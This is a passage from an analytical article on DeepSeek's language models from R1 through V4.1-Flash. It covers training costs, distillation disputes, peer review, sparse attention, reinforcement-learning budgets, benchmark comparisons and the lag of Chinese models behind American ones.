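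An even cheaper way to train small models was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter model more than 10,000 steps of RL, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that further progress might still require stronger base models and more RL. It gave RL a much larger budget in V3.2 that December. This fits the sceptics' view in January that catching up was easier than reaching the next frontier.

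### "Completely shot down"

Some coverage drew much bigger conclusions. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* cited a projection by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a new model might one day cost more than $100 billion, and said his claims "appear to have been completely shot down". But Amodei was forecasting the cost of future frontier models, which can't be tested against the cost of R1's post-training.

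CTV News and TechSpot compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. V3's $5.576 million would have been the fairer comparison because it includes pre-training, though the gap would still have been large.

Other outlets reported this correctly the same day. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out that the figure excluded the much larger cost of V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, added roughly $6 million for the base model and noted that the total was still well below the tens of millions that rival models were thought to have cost.

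The mention of A100s also attracted attention because DeepSeek had not previously acknowledged owning any, although High-Flyer's stock of them was well known. A more serious allegation had come in June, when American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The supplement cannot settle that dispute, because it lists only the chips DeepSeek used for R1.

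### What the referees could check

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face and one of the referees, called it "a very welcome precedent". In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and added detail about its training data and safety. The paper rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024.

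R1's performance was easiest to check because its parameters were public. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reported that DeepSeek had opened its models to outside scientists for the Nature publication. The supplement also addresses the concern that R1 had seen the test questions during training. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

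The cost is harder to verify. Anyone can multiply 512 chips by 198 hours, but the hours are DeepSeek's own figure. Epoch calculated that V3's reported chip time was, if anything, high for a model of its design, and found no evidence of underreporting. R1-Zero's reported cost is also surprisingly high for the number of answers, which would be odd if DeepSeek were trying to make its training look cheap.

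The referees also asked about distillation. In January OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If R1 had learned to reason that way, its low cost would have depended partly on OpenAI's spending. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's pre-training data, which came from web pages and e-books, included many answers that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted online. V3 might have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not added those answers on purpose.

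DeepSeek published samples of its training data but not the full set, so outsiders could not confirm this. It did offer an experiment as indirect evidence. It applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1 or any other reasoning model existed to copy from. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of the same model. RL could evidently improve reasoning without examples from a reasoning model, though 22.3% is a long way from R1's 79.8%. (The result also sits awkwardly with DeepSeek's report that RL had failed on a 7-billion-parameter model, unless the specialised maths training made the difference.)

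Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples, but other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that DeepSeek probably didn't need them. He thought it fairly clear by then that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". The replication results are good evidence that the method works, but they cannot prove what DeepSeek did.

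In 2026 Anthropic made a related accusation. According to Denain and Wu, it alleged that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude in a large distillation campaign, and that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had extracted fewer. Anthropic competes with all three companies. Its allegation concerns Claude, so even if it is true, it does not show that DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers to train R1.

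## December 2025 and after: V3.2 and the revised judgements

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In the accompanying report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company reported that the model came close to GPT-5 in mathematics, but conceded that it knew less about the world than its leading competitors because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it.

V3.2 was still built on the V3 base model from December 2024. DeepSeek started with the last version of V3.1 and made two main changes. It added a way to process long texts with less compute, and it used much more reinforcement learning.

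### Reading 2,048 tokens instead of 131,072

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. This is a growing expense, because reasoning models write long answers and agents accumulate long records of what they have done. DeepSeek's sparse attention adds a selection step:

1. A small component called the indexer compares the new token with every earlier token and gives each earlier token a relevance score.
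2. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The main attention mechanism reads only those 2,048.

At V3.2's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the main mechanism reads 64 times fewer entries for each new token. The total saving is smaller because the indexer still scans everything, though it does far less arithmetic per token than the main mechanism and can use 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which earlier tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used to pre-train V3.

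The shortcut seems to have reduced quality little, if at all. In September, DeepSeek had released an experimental version of V3.2 with the same post-training recipe as the last version of V3.1. The two models had almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and the experimental model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. DeepSeek estimated the model's running costs from a service that still used H800s. V3.2 therefore fits the argument made in January that DeepSeek would get more out of old chips through clever engineering.

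### A larger budget for RL

DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on V3.2's post-training as on pre-training. V3's post-training had cost only 0.2% as much as its pre-training, and the $294,000 spent on R1 was between 5% and 6% of V3's pre-training cost. If the 10% is relative to V3's original pre-training cost, it would be about $530,000.

DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. These models generated examples to train a single model, which then went through RL on a mixture of tasks. The company still used GRPO, with changes to keep longer runs stable. One change addressed a mismatch between the software that generated an answer and the software that trained on it. V3-type models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the two programs sometimes selected different parameters for the same text. DeepSeek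 therefore recorded which parameters were used to generate each answer and used the same ones in training.

DeepSeek also assembled about 85,000 RL tasks for agents, most of them web searches and repairs to real software. An AI agent generated 4,417 of the rest, along with 1,827 simulated environments for training. One generated task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel or restaurant, on a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. RL on the generated tasks alone improved the model's scores on three tests of tool use, while RL on only code and search did not.

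### Strong in maths, weaker in knowledge

DeepSeek also built an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning and penalised less for long answers. The company's own results put both models beside two American ones:

| Test | V3.2 | Speciale | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 93.1% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2386 | 2701 | 2537 | 2708 |
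| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.1% | – | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| MCP-Mark (tool use) | 38.0% | – | 50.9% | 43.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions only) | 25.1% | 30.6% | 26.3% | 37.7% |

Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also solved 10 of the 12 problems from the world finals of a university programming contest, which would have placed it second.

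These results took a lot of inference compute. Speciale used an average of 77,000 tokens on a Codeforces problem, compared with 22,000 for Gemini 3 Pro, and earned about the same rating. For the International Olympiad in Informatics, where it also reached gold, DeepSeek generated 500 candidate solutions to each problem, filtered them and submitted 50, the most the rules allow. A model that is cheap per token can still be expensive per solved problem, so DeepSeek limited the length of ordinary V3.2's answers more strictly.

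### "Appears to be widening"

The Diplomat predicted in January that no laboratory could keep a lasting lead. In December DeepSeek wrote that the gap between closed and open-source models "appears to be widening". It blamed three weaknesses of open models: inefficient attention, too little computation in post-training, and poor performance as agents. DeepSeek designed V3.2 to fix all three, so this diagnosis also helped promote the model.

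The admission at the end of the report is harder to dismiss as marketing. DeepSeek wrote that V3.2's world knowledge lagged behind that of the leading models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations during training. It planned to use more computation for pre-training in future, but did not say in that passage whether it had used less because of a shortage of chips, a shortage of money or its own choice.

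The blog Geopolitechs concluded in *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* that computing power still decided who led. It also relayed a more hopeful comment from DeepSeek researcher Gou Zhibin, who thought Gemini 3 had shown that larger pre-training still worked, and Speciale had shown that more RL on very long texts could bring equally large gains. The test results support him on maths, where Speciale overtook Gemini. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends much more on knowledge, Speciale improved on V3.2 but remained seven points behind Gemini. DeepSeek needed more computing power for either larger pre-training or more RL.

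### V4 and a disputed lag

DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to pre-train V4-Pro as it had used for V3. This estimate assumes that training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used for each token multiplied by the number of training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion parameters per token and 33 trillion pre-training tokens for V4-Pro. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Pro scored 57.9%, about 20 points more than any other open model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

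DeepSeek also kept making its models more efficient. V4 compresses each group of earlier tokens into a single entry before applying attention. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for storing earlier tokens that V3.2 would need.

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the frontier by three to six months. The American government's evaluators at CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026). V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen, but on CAISI's tests it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

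| CAISI's results | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4-Pro did much better on the public tests. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to, so private tests may give a fairer picture. This time CAISI had also committed to a set of tests before seeing the scores, which partly answers the earlier objection that it could pick the ones DeepSeek failed.

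CAISI's findings on price became more favourable to DeepSeek. In September 2025 it had found an American model that matched V3.1 and cost 35% less. It later compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

V4 caused much less excitement than R1. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *DeepSeek's V4 Model Shows Widening Gap with US Frontier AI* that it landed "not with a bang but a whimper". The headline goes further than CAISI, which described the American lead as usually about eight months and did not say in its findings that the lead was growing.

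### A bigger company and a cheaper model

In 2026 DeepSeek stopped being a small laboratory funded by a hedge fund. It raised about $7.4 billion in June, its first outside financing, and by July was planning another round at a valuation of about $74 billion, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). DeepSeek said it aimed to at least double its staff across departments, including its data-centre teams. It was also hiring engineers to design its own AI chip.

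Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the technology group Tencent was the largest outside investor, with about 10 billion yuan. Liu also noted that the head of one product team had just advertised about 150 engineering jobs. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis had counted about 150 employees in the whole company.

This evidence doesn't contradict the earlier training cost figures, but it suggests that DeepSeek itself did not expect to stay near the frontier with the team and money it had when it made R1.

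But DeepSeek's models kept getting cheaper to run. V4-Flash, the small version of V4, beat the April preview of V4-Pro in several independent tests, and DeepSeek released an improved V4-Pro on 13 August. A week later, *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a model that handles more than text.

V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, far fewer than V4-Pro's 49 billion. DeepSeek (2026) reported that it still outperformed V4-Pro, and credited new pre-training methods and larger-scale RL. Four days later, the company began sending V4-Pro's users to the new model. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that early outside tests suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability.

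### How far behind in late 2026?

Epoch AI, which is independent of any government, combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison from May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In January 2025, David Sacks had put the American lead at three to six months.

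In October, Bloomberg Intelligence compared models on the LiveBench benchmark, where V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap was 3%, down from 15% early in the year, the Chinese site Ifeng reported in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力* (2026). Such percentages make the trailing model look closer than it is, because scores bunch together as they approach 100. V4.1-Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

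DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, which brought it even closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading Chinese model in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It was fourth, three points behind the best American model, Park (2026) reported on 26 October in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*.

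The gap also depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which CAISI and its British counterpart published in July, included a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

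The October rankings predate the American releases of November. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

### Who changed their mind

M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, had doubted the excitement from the start, writing early in 2025 that one could argue "nothing much actually changed" because of DeepSeek. A year later, in *DeepSought*, Siegler (2026) quoted his old posts and repeated the judgement, calling R1 a Sputnik moment "that sputtered". He noted that Nvidia had recovered and become the first company worth $5 trillion, and that DeepSeek's app had fallen from first place in the American App Store to outside the top 500. These facts concern investors and consumers,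 and don't show whether R1 changed how laboratories build models. Siegler did grant that DeepSeek had helped China take the lead in open models, which is a substantial change.

He also reported a disagreement at Davos that January. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the Western response to R1 "a massive overreaction" and said China's best work was six months behind. Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral called the idea of a Chinese lag a "fairy tale". Both men run competitors of DeepSeek. Mistral also releases open models, as DeepSeek does.

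In 2025, SemiAnalysis blamed Huawei's hardware for R2's delay, but in October 2026 it predicted that DeepSeek would come to rely on that hardware. Huawei had released better chips in the meantime, so both judgements could be right.

DeepSeek's own position changed the most. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but two years later his company was raising billions. DeepSeek had also initially reported how little computation it used, then later described this as a weakness.

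The January argument against export controls persisted. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, wrote in October 2026 that China's progress raised further doubts about whether American dominance could last.

### What the sceptics got wrong

The most aggressive sceptics said or implied that DeepSeek's costs were fake. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and Epoch found no sign of underreporting in its calculations. Alexandr Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s, about five times the better-founded estimates, is also still unsupported.

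Wang also predicted that chip controls would limit DeepSeek from then on, and the Foundation for American Innovation expected them to hurt the company more over time. DeepSeek's remark about training computation partly supports both predictions. But the company tripled its pre-training computation for V4, and by October 2026 its distance from the leaders had not clearly grown. If the American official's allegation about smuggled chips is true, weak enforcement may explain some of this. The predictions would then have been wrong about the controls as enforced, though perhaps not about stricter ones.

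In contest maths, DeepSeek's lag behind the leaders did not grow, although SemiAnalysis had expected their gains in reasoning to become slower to copy. R1 came close to o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, and V3.2 came within two points of GPT-5 on AIME about four months after GPT-5's release. The prediction looks better over a wider range of tasks, since CAISI judged that DeepSeek drew level with GPT-5 only with V4, eight months after GPT-5's release.
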